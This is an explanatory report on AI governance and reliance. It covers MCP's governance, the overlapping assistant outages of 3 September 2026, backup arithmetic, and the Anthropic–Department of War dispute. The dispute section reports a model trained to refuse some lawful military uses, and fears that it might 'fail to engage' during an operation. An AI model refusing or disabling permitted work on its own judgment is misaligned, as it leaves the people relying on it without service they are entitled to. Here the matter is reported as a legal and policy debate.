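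From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam from large networks of hijacked computers, and it was hard to keep blocklists up to date. The big mail providers trained filters on messages from many customers. These filters worked better, and much less spam reached inboxes. But senders received no explanation when a message disappeared, and the providers owned the data needed to check a decision. The main industry group on email abuse restricted its membership and kept its proceedings private.

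Both changes can happen together. In a hypothetical example, a provider with a million users cuts the spam each of them sees from ten messages a day to one, which removes nine million unwanted messages daily. If the same filter hides the clinic's reminders to 400 patients, the provider's overall error rate barely changes. The clinic can still run its own mail server, but that doesn't get its messages into its patients' inboxes.

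Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't settle whether better filtering required this loss. Some secrecy was probably necessary, because a spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that pass it. But the need for secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing to review a single sender's complaint, since providers could have kept the filters secret and still offered the clinic an appeal.

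### How well the comparison fits MCP

Gamba and colleagues find some of the same warning signs in MCP. Anyone can read the specification and the published discussions, but users' organisations have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision have no independent way to challenge it. MCP's institutions also formed quickly. It had a foundation about a year after its release, whereas EasyList ran for five years before the first major commercial settlement over acceptable adverts, and volunteers ran spam blocklists for eight years before the industry group formed.

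However, their account of who decides is partly wrong. They write that membership tier determines the outcome of proposals, which confuses the Governing Board with the Core Maintainers. The evidence for company influence is the maintainers' employers and Anthropic's control of the veto, not the fee scale. They also describe a process in which anyone can submit a change, but formal review now requires a working group's sponsorship, following a proposal dated 17 September 2026 in the Model Context Protocol project's register, so it is less open than they suggest.

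They also understate what others can see by saying that only the provider running an agent can read its tool calls. The wholesaler's server receives every call made to it. The protocol's July version puts the name of each tool in a part of the message that gateways can read easily, so a hospital that sends its agents' traffic through its own gateway can record the calls and block some of them. If the assistant is hosted, the hospital may depend on the supplier to route the traffic that way.

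Four histories are too few to establish a law, and Gamba and colleagues chose them knowing how they had turned out. They also judged for themselves whether each condition held. They do say what would count against their theory, such as users easily regaining control after losing it in all three dimensions. A stronger test would look for such cases among ordinary industry standards, including some that nobody remembers as political disputes. The comparison is a good reason to examine MCP's governance early, but it is not enough to predict how that governance will turn out.

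MCP also reduces an institution's dependence on any one assistant by making it easier to replace. Suppose a hospital uses three assistants with twelve internal systems. If each assistant needs its own connector for each system, the hospital needs 36 connectors. If all three assistants support MCP, it needs only twelve servers, and it can replace one assistant with another that supports MCP without building twelve new connectors. The hospital would still have to move its instructions, review its permissions and retrain staff. None of the four earlier technologies gave users a comparable way to replace the platform itself.

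Gamba and colleagues propose remedies including formal standing for users and the public, a procedure for challenging changes that harm users, and a legal duty to users like the one financial advisers owe their clients. These would help the hospital's specialist, whose proposal could fail because nobody in the project shares her concern. Another proposal, to let outsiders read agents' tool calls, needs tighter limits. A hospital's calls may contain patients' names and negotiated prices, so only auditors bound by confidentiality should see them.

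A smaller step would be to adopt a rule other standards bodies already have. The Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee the internet's technical standards, directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict. The Agentic AI Foundation describes its purpose as advancing the public interest in agentic AI, but Gamba and colleagues find no mandate binding its board to that purpose.

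### The case for neutral industry governance

Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, argues that the foundation keeps a few companies from privately controlling how important technology develops. Competing suppliers are more willing to build on a standard if no rival can change it alone. These suppliers also employ many of the people who know what will work at scale, and a rule protects nobody unless a major assistant implements it. Nalley adds that the Technical Committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, and that the foundation had 146 members by late February 2026.

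Nalley's main example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display a form or chart inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and launched it on 26 January 2026, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance with making this possible. But the project's register dates the proposal to 21 November 2025, 18 days before the foundation's launch. The companies may already have known about the planned donation, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had also adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so rivals were willing to start cooperating without neutral ownership, though it may help them continue.

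A better argument for MCP is that it changes predictably. The July release included a promise that deprecated features would keep working for at least twelve months. Slack gave existing apps only about a month. A hospital that depends on a dozen connectors has good reason to prefer MCP's policy, even without a vote on the next version.

### What open code allows

MCP's code and specification are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The hospital can run its own servers and build its own assistant. If many users disliked the direction the maintainers took, those users could continue with their own version of MCP, as EasyList's users could with that list.

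Hospitals that wanted a new version of MCP could not make ChatGPT or Claude support it. The supplier of a hosted assistant decides when to adopt even an official update. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, Anthropic promised that support for the July version would reach Claude's products "soon". Anthropic also runs its own directory of connectors. If only a few hospitals' own assistants could use the new version, those hospitals would lose access to most of the products their staff want.

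The hospital can still enforce rules on its own side of the connection. Its purchasing server can reject any order above £2,000, whichever assistant sends it. The server can also ask for the manager's confirmation, but it receives only an answer from the client, and the hospital may not be able to tell whether a person gave it. To make certain, the hospital could hold the order until the manager signs in to the purchasing system and approves it there. It can do this without changing MCP or getting the supplier's agreement. But if the hospital wants the assistant to show every order before sending it, or to compare wholesalers in a fair sequence, it has to persuade the supplier or run its own assistant.

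## When the assistants stop: the outages of 3 September 2026

MCP can make it easier to replace one assistant with another, but this helps only if the replacement is working. On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Outages of single assistants are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once, as Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026).

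### The day in one time zone

The table gives times in UTC, which was then four hours ahead of New York and seven ahead of California.

| Service | Trouble first logged | End of the trouble | Explanation given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Cursor | 14:17 | 16:31 | Errors in Anthropic's models |
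| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix applied 15:17, declared over 16:55 | A routing error |

Claude's failure was partial. Anthropic reported "elevated errors", which means more requests than usual failed. Its status log, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), lists seven affected models at the worst point and two by 15:25. The company later attributed the errors to its infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

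Grok was down the longest. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, blamed its Memphis centre but did not say what had gone wrong there, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

A routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex. Users reported "404" errors, which a web server returns when it can't find a page, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

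Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several suppliers, was the only confirmed case on 3 September of a failure passing from one company's product to another's. In its status log, copied in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), Cursor blamed an "upstream Anthropic issue". It posted its first notice 51 minutes after Anthropic's. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor also cited the trouble at Grok.

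Reports differ on when ChatGPT failed. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) includes a copy of OpenAI's log that starts at 14:58 and records the fix at 15:50, while IsDown's copy has 14:43 and 15:17. Xinhua's report of OpenAI's account uses the earlier times, so OpenAI probably corrected the log after Pulsetic copied it.

The length of the overlap depends on what counts as an outage. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three assistants had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from OpenAI's first notice to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT's outage ended with the fix at 15:17, the overlap was 34 minutes. But OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later, so the overlap was probably between 34 and 93 minutes.

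Google's Gemini may have failed too, but this is less certain. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitoring showed a jump in failed requests and user complaints between about 14:45 and 15:15. Google listed no matching Gemini incident. According to IBTimes Australia, Google did report a fault with newly created access keys in AI Studio, its service for developers, but this was much narrower than a general outage.

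### How often assistants fail

The likelihood of three outages overlapping by chance depends partly on how often each service fails. The network-testing company Ookla studied reports that American users sent to Downdetector, a website for reporting outages, between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It defined a major disruption day as one with more than ten times a service's normal number of reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), leading AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. These add up to 51, so a date on which two services had major disruptions counts twice.

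The increase is large, but user reports are a rough measure of reliability. A service whose customers complain every day has a high normal level of reports, so a moderate outage may not pass the threshold. A fast-growing service could pass it more easily if its normal level was calculated when it had fewer users. Users may also blame the wrong product, and staff at a hospital whose software calls a model directly may never visit Downdetector.

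Websites that collect outage reports can also give opposite impressions of the same day. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most for a ChatGPT outage in over a year. Reports on Pulsetic peaked at 185 an hour for Claude and only 11 an hour for OpenAI.

The suppliers' own logs also show more trouble at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but the gap is smaller. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 55 incidents lasting about 282 hours in total and OpenAI reported 23 lasting about 80 hours, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026). That is a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in logged hours, compared with almost 20 to 1 in Ookla's disruption days for the quarter. The logs have weaknesses too, because each supplier decides what to list and a minor fault in one feature can stay open for days.

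### Coincidence, shared suppliers or moving users

The three outages may have been unrelated. In February, Anthropic had an incident open about 42% of the time and OpenAI about 12%, assuming that each supplier's own incidents did not overlap. If the two suppliers' incidents were independent, both would have had one open about 5% of the time, or 34 hours in the month. Some overlap between Claude and ChatGPT incidents is therefore normal, though most of these incidents were minor. Claude had incidents on three successive days in mid-August, according to its status page (Anthropic, 2026).

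A third serious outage in the same morning is harder to explain as chance. Grok's developer, then called xAI, reported no incidents in February, and on 3 September Grok's first notice came four minutes after Claude's.

A shared supplier could explain that. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is the largest known tenant of SpaceX's two groups of data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and it also rents part of Colossus 2. The whole arrangement covers about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

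Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Reflection, another AI company, agreed to rent chips in Colossus 2 from July for $150 million a month. Epoch AI (2026) also lists an agreement for Cursor to use Colossus. The research firm IDC (2026) notes that SpaceX now controls Cursor as well as Grok, so Cursor isn't an independent tenant. OpenAI is not among the known tenants.

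If Claude's requests were split between Memphis and other sites, an outage in Memphis would have caused the partial failure that Anthropic reported. Most Claude models recovered while Grok was still down, which could mean that Anthropic moved work to other sites or that it had a separate fault. Anthropic has not said that Memphis was involved.

On 3 September, the public status pages of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad failure that could explain all the outages, as Tauschek notes. A fault at a shared supplier can still stop an assistant. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its infrastructure providers extended routine maintenance to more network equipment than it intended on 23 July 2026, which removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. After the first repair, the provider's automatic defences against attack began dropping legitimate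 traffic, and ChatGPT did not fully recover until almost seven hours after the trouble began.

The third possibility is that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok moved to other assistants and overloaded them. Something like this may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity failed on the same day. Perplexity's website was over capacity because of a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*.

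This explanation does not fit ChatGPT's failure very well. The failure began more than an hour after the others, which left time for users to move, but overloaded servers usually respond slowly or reject requests because there are too many. A "404" error is more typical of misdirected traffic, which matches OpenAI's account. The timing of Gemini's reported errors fits the explanation better, because they began within minutes of ChatGPT's and stopped at about the time OpenAI applied its fix.

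No common cause has been established. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open both coincidence and a shared dependency that public status pages do not show. The most likely explanation seems to be that Claude and Grok were affected by a shared fault in Memphis and ChatGPT by an unrelated mistake at OpenAI, though only Anthropic and SpaceXAI can confirm the shared fault.

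Their internal records could settle most of the question. If Memphis caused Claude's errors, the failed requests should have gone there, and the errors should have started when the site failed. If users switching from other assistants overloaded ChatGPT, its traffic should have risen before 14:43, and the failures should have occurred mostly on servers that had run out of capacity. If the outages were a coincidence, the records should show a separate trigger at each company and ordinary traffic beforehand. Such explanations can come quickly. After a failure in December 2025, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) identified a network routing mistake within an hour of the recovery.

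### The arithmetic of a backup

A hospital might reasonably respond by paying for a second assistant. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the year, about 0.9 hours.

If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, that cause leaves the hospital without either service for 8.8 hours a year. Chance overlaps add slightly less time than before, bringing the total to about 9.5 hours. In general, if each service is down for a share *p* of the year and a share *c* of that downtime has a common cause, the hospital has no service for about *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)² of the year.

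| Share of downtime with a common cause | Hours a year with both down |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 44 |
| All | 87.6 |

Even a 1% share almost doubles the time without service. But in the 10% case, the second service still prevents about 78 of the 87.6 hours of downtime, so it is well worth having. A third service adds much less, because if the same tenth of downtime affects all three, the time without service falls only from 9.5 to 8.8 hours.

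These figures assume that the backup can take over all the work. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 requests an hour, but its contract with the second supplier allows only 400. If the failures are independent, the backup is available for 86.7 of the 87.6 hours when the main service is down, and 60% of the requests fail during that time. The hospital loses as much work as it would in 53 hours without any service. In this example, the hospital loses more than five times as much work to the lack of capacity as it did to the common cause.

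The arithmetic also ignores wrong answers. Two services can both be running and make the same mistake, as the experiments on correlated errors showed.

### Who is served when capacity runs short

A backup that works for one hospital may not work when everyone needs it at once. Suppose three suppliers normally handle 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 requests a minute, and each could handle a fifth more. If the largest one fails, the other two can take only 10,000 of its 50,000 requests. If software then retries each of the remaining 40,000 three times within the minute, the two working services receive another 120,000 attempts, more than the 100,000 requests all three suppliers normally handle.

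On 3 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted logins and conversations in ChatGPT, and the extra load from retries slowed recovery in one region, according to OpenAI (2026). In another incident, OpenAI had enough servers overall but accidentally sent too much web traffic to a small share of them, which made ChatGPT unavailable to the affected users for about 40 minutes.

Suppliers can protect their systems with rate limits, like those Slack applies to apps. Some suppliers also sell priority processing, so that certain customers' requests go first.

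In an invented example, a supplier's capacity falls from 1,500 requests a minute to 900. Customers who pay for priority want to send 800 requests a minute, and everyone else wants to send 700. If the supplier cuts every customer by the same proportion, each gets 60% of what they need. If it serves the priority customers first, they get all 800 of their requests, and the others get 100 of their 700, about 14%.

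A hospital that pays for priority with its main supplier may therefore still have low priority with its backup. If the backup supplier raises rate limits as customers spend more, an account kept only for emergencies will have a low limit when the hospital needs it. The hospital can ask both suppliers for a guaranteed rate, but reserved capacity costs money even in a year without an outage.

Giving priority to customers who pay provides the supplier with money and a reason to build spare capacity. It can also put an emergency department ahead of someone planning a holiday, who needs an answer less. But the ability to pay is a poor guide to need. A bank's marketing team could outbid a small clinic unless the supplier reserves some capacity for essential services.

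Paying for priority does not guarantee good service either. OpenAI (2026) reports that during an incident on 2 June 2026, priority requests slowed down along with ordinary ones, and Codex wrongly rejected some requests as too frequent. Some faults do affect only cheaper plans, such as one on 1 September recorded in Pingoru's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans* (2026).

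An assistant can stop when its models are working if it reaches a limit on another service it depends on. In February 2026, heavy traffic pushed some of Cursor's agents over the rate limits on their connection to GitHub, according to IsDown's *Bugbot and Cloud Agents Degraded* (2026). A second model supplier wouldn't have helped, because the agents would have needed the same connection with either supplier's model.

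Anthropic could also lose the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that SpaceX could use this to reclaim its chips if it needs them for Grok. A hospital that uses Claude therefore relies partly on SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic.

### Measuring dependence by taking the assistant away

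The best evidence of how much an institution depends on an assistant comes from comparing people's work before and after they lose access. The length of an outage does not show this, because a three-hour outage might force one hospital to cancel operations while another catches up by the evening.

In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT's early outages, especially for companies with recent news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. It is weaker evidence that they depended on it, because an investor who waits an hour for ChatGPT to return may lose very little.

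A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

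Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and complicated this result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from the model. These results concern a 2023 chatbot that people consulted alongside their work. An office whose agent now completes whole tasks might lose much more in an outage.

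None of these studies measured whether people had become worse at the work itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

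Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, they did not randomly choose which doctors would become used to the AI, and they had no comparison group of similar centres without it, so other changes at the same time may have contributed. For example, the total number of examinations rose sharply after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The study involved only 19 doctors, all experienced, and was too short to show whether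 the decline would continue or whether practice would reverse it.

A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to use the AI for several months while others worked without it, and then have both groups examine patients unaided. It would also need to follow the doctors after they stopped using the AI. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to check for lost skill but not a reliable estimate of how much skill people lose. The result also may not apply to office work, where a language model might draft a contract instead of marking a spot on a screen.

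An institution can measure its own dependence more directly by recording how much of each task staff complete in the first hour, day and week without the assistant, and how many mistakes they make. The hospital's purchasing office might complete 90% of its urgent orders and none of its contract reviews. That would matter little in a three-hour outage but would be serious if a government order or a broken contract removed the assistant for months.

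### Choosing and testing a fallback

Some work needs no fallback because it can wait. Tauschek recommends sorting tasks by the harm an interruption would cause and setting a recovery time for each. The hospital could delay meeting summaries for a day, but it would need another way to order blood-test supplies within an hour. The main fallbacks for urgent work protect against different failures.

| Fallback | Main strength | Main weakness |
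| --- | --- | --- |
| Second supplier | Similar quality with little equipment to maintain | May share a dependency or lack capacity |
| Open model on the hospital's own computers | Can work without an outside AI supplier | Often less capable, and the hospital must repair it |
| Manual procedure | Needs no AI | Slower, and staff may be out of practice |

A second supplier is usually the easiest backup to add, especially through a multi-model gateway. The hospital should first list everything the two assistants rely on, including the cloud, sign-in system and connectors. In June 2025, a fault at Google Cloud also stopped several services at Cloudflare, a separate company that relied on its storage. Four months later, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted both ChatGPT and Slack, Tauschek reports. A hospital that kept its outage instructions in Slack might have lost them along with the assistant.

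Ticong suggests testing the switch by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. The hospital should do this on a busy morning with the full load of requests, because a test with ten requests wouldn't reveal a limit of 400 an hour. It should also check the backup's answers on past cases where the correct answer is known.

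The test should interrupt an agent halfway through a task. Suppose the first assistant submits an order for infusion tubing and fails before recording it. The second might order the tubing again. If every order carries a unique number and the purchasing system rejects any number it has already processed, the second assistant can safely repeat the step. A *circuit breaker*, software that temporarily stops sending requests to a failing service, would also keep the hospital from adding to the overload.

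Running an open model locally gives an institution more control. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an opinion piece, proposes sending every request through an internal gateway and gradually moving work to models on the institution's own hardware. Because these models may be less capable, it recommends starting with simple, low-risk tasks and running the local model alongside the existing one until the local one proves good enough. It warns that some licences let the developer withdraw permission to use a model after an institution has downloaded it.

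The essay treats full independence as the only durable solution, which is too strong a claim for most hospitals. Their own computers can fail too, and a small technical team may take longer to repair them than a large supplier would. A small local model for urgent tasks, with outside suppliers for the rest, may be more reliable for the money.

To test the local model, the hospital could disconnect it from the internet and run a day of past requests at the rate they originally arrived. This would reveal whether the model depends on an outside service, such as one that checks its licence or retrieves documents. The hospital should repeat the test without the usual specialist, since an outage may happen while that person is on holiday.

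A manual procedure is the last resort when the internet, the gateway or the hospital's own computers fail. It needs current telephone numbers, printed forms, someone with authority to approve spending, and staff who still know how to do the work. The Polish study suggests that staff should regularly do some cases without AI, even though this gives up some of the assistant's benefit.

The hospital could turn off the purchasing office's assistant for half a day each quarter, with a manager ready to turn it back on if patients might be harmed. New staff should take part, since some may never have worked without it. If the office normally handles 200 orders in a morning and manages only 70 by hand, the hospital can bring in more people or decide in advance which 70 orders to place first.

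## Supplier limits and customer demands: Anthropic and the US Department of War

The September outages ended within hours, but by then the US military had spent months removing Claude from its systems because of a dispute over how it could use the model. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results.

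### From a contract to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

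Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and develop weapons, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

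Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, began exchanging emails and draft terms in December. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

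The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. One of the 3 March determinations did not reach the company until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic (2026)).

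### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, software could build a detailed profile of each person from millions of records that reveal little on their own.

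Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models fail, and that it was not questioning the department's military expertise. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose, so its objection was moral as well as technical. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

According to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said that in December Anthropic's leaders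 had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit, but a commander with minutes to respond to an attack could not wait for that call.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState, Anthropic put press reports in the court record that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

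Supporters of the department made a broader argument about reliance. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

### One dispute under two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because each law sends disputes to a different one.

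| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
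| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Lin ruled that § 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained only standard statements that none were available. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

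Lin found that the government had also violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that military suppliers stop all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of § 3252, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the wording of § 4713 is broader and does not require hostility.

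### Training as manipulation

The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Katsas took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic deliberately controls how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function, which is one of the harms the law lists. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

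He also gave a practical reason, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as courts often do. If a sports league bans "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" an opponent, it probably does not mean to ban handshakes. By the same reasoning, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Henderson warned that any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes could now face designation. According to National Law Review, the majority's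 reading might cover a supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out software updates.

Henderson's reading fits the text better, because if any deliberate control of a product counts, the words about sabotage and malice add very little. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But a weapon that fails because of an openly stated restriction is as dangerous to the soldiers relying on it as one that fails because of sabotage.

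The department could avoid that danger by buying from someone else, so the disagreement is partly about whether its ordinary buying powers are enough. In the California case, the government argued that those powers would not deal adequately with Claude inside a subcontractor's product. Lin answered that existing rules appear to cover subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

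### Opposite conclusions from the same negotiations

The different wording explains why the two designations fared differently, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage and was punishing the company for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. It concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused to accept the contract term.

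The timing doesn't show whether the department was responding to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of its position, because both came in the same statement. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic is stronger evidence of punishment, because it would cover companies that pose no danger to a weapons system. One example is a company that sells the military boots and uses Claude in its accounts department. However, that ban was at issue only in California.

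Lin also thought it inconsistent for the department to call Anthropic a security risk after threatening to compel it to supply Claude because Claude was essential to national security. This argument is weaker, since an institution can depend on a supplier it does not trust, and that dependence may increase the risk the supplier poses.

Neither case is over. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for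 refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The forecast rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is weak evidence because the number is so small.

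The government appealed Lin's temporary order of 26 March in the California case, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled (AP, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her August ruling too. For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, while other federal agencies may use it.

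### Who can restrict or stop the model

Much of the argument about a "veto" treats several kinds of control as one. The table separates them for Claude on the department's systems.

| Means of control | Who holds it | Can the other side see it in use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Both sides, since both must agree | The department can read the terms; Anthropic cannot see whether it obeys them |
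| Trained behaviour | Anthropic, before delivery | The department sees refusals, but may miss subtler changes |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a new model; the department approves it | The department knows that the model is new, but not everything that has changed |
| Service cut-off | The department and its contractors | Yes, immediately |
| Procurement ban | The government | Anthropic sees the ban, but may learn the reasons later |

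Lin found that the two limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov records risk scores for them, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the system cannot block anything. If an officer used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably learn of it only if someone told it.

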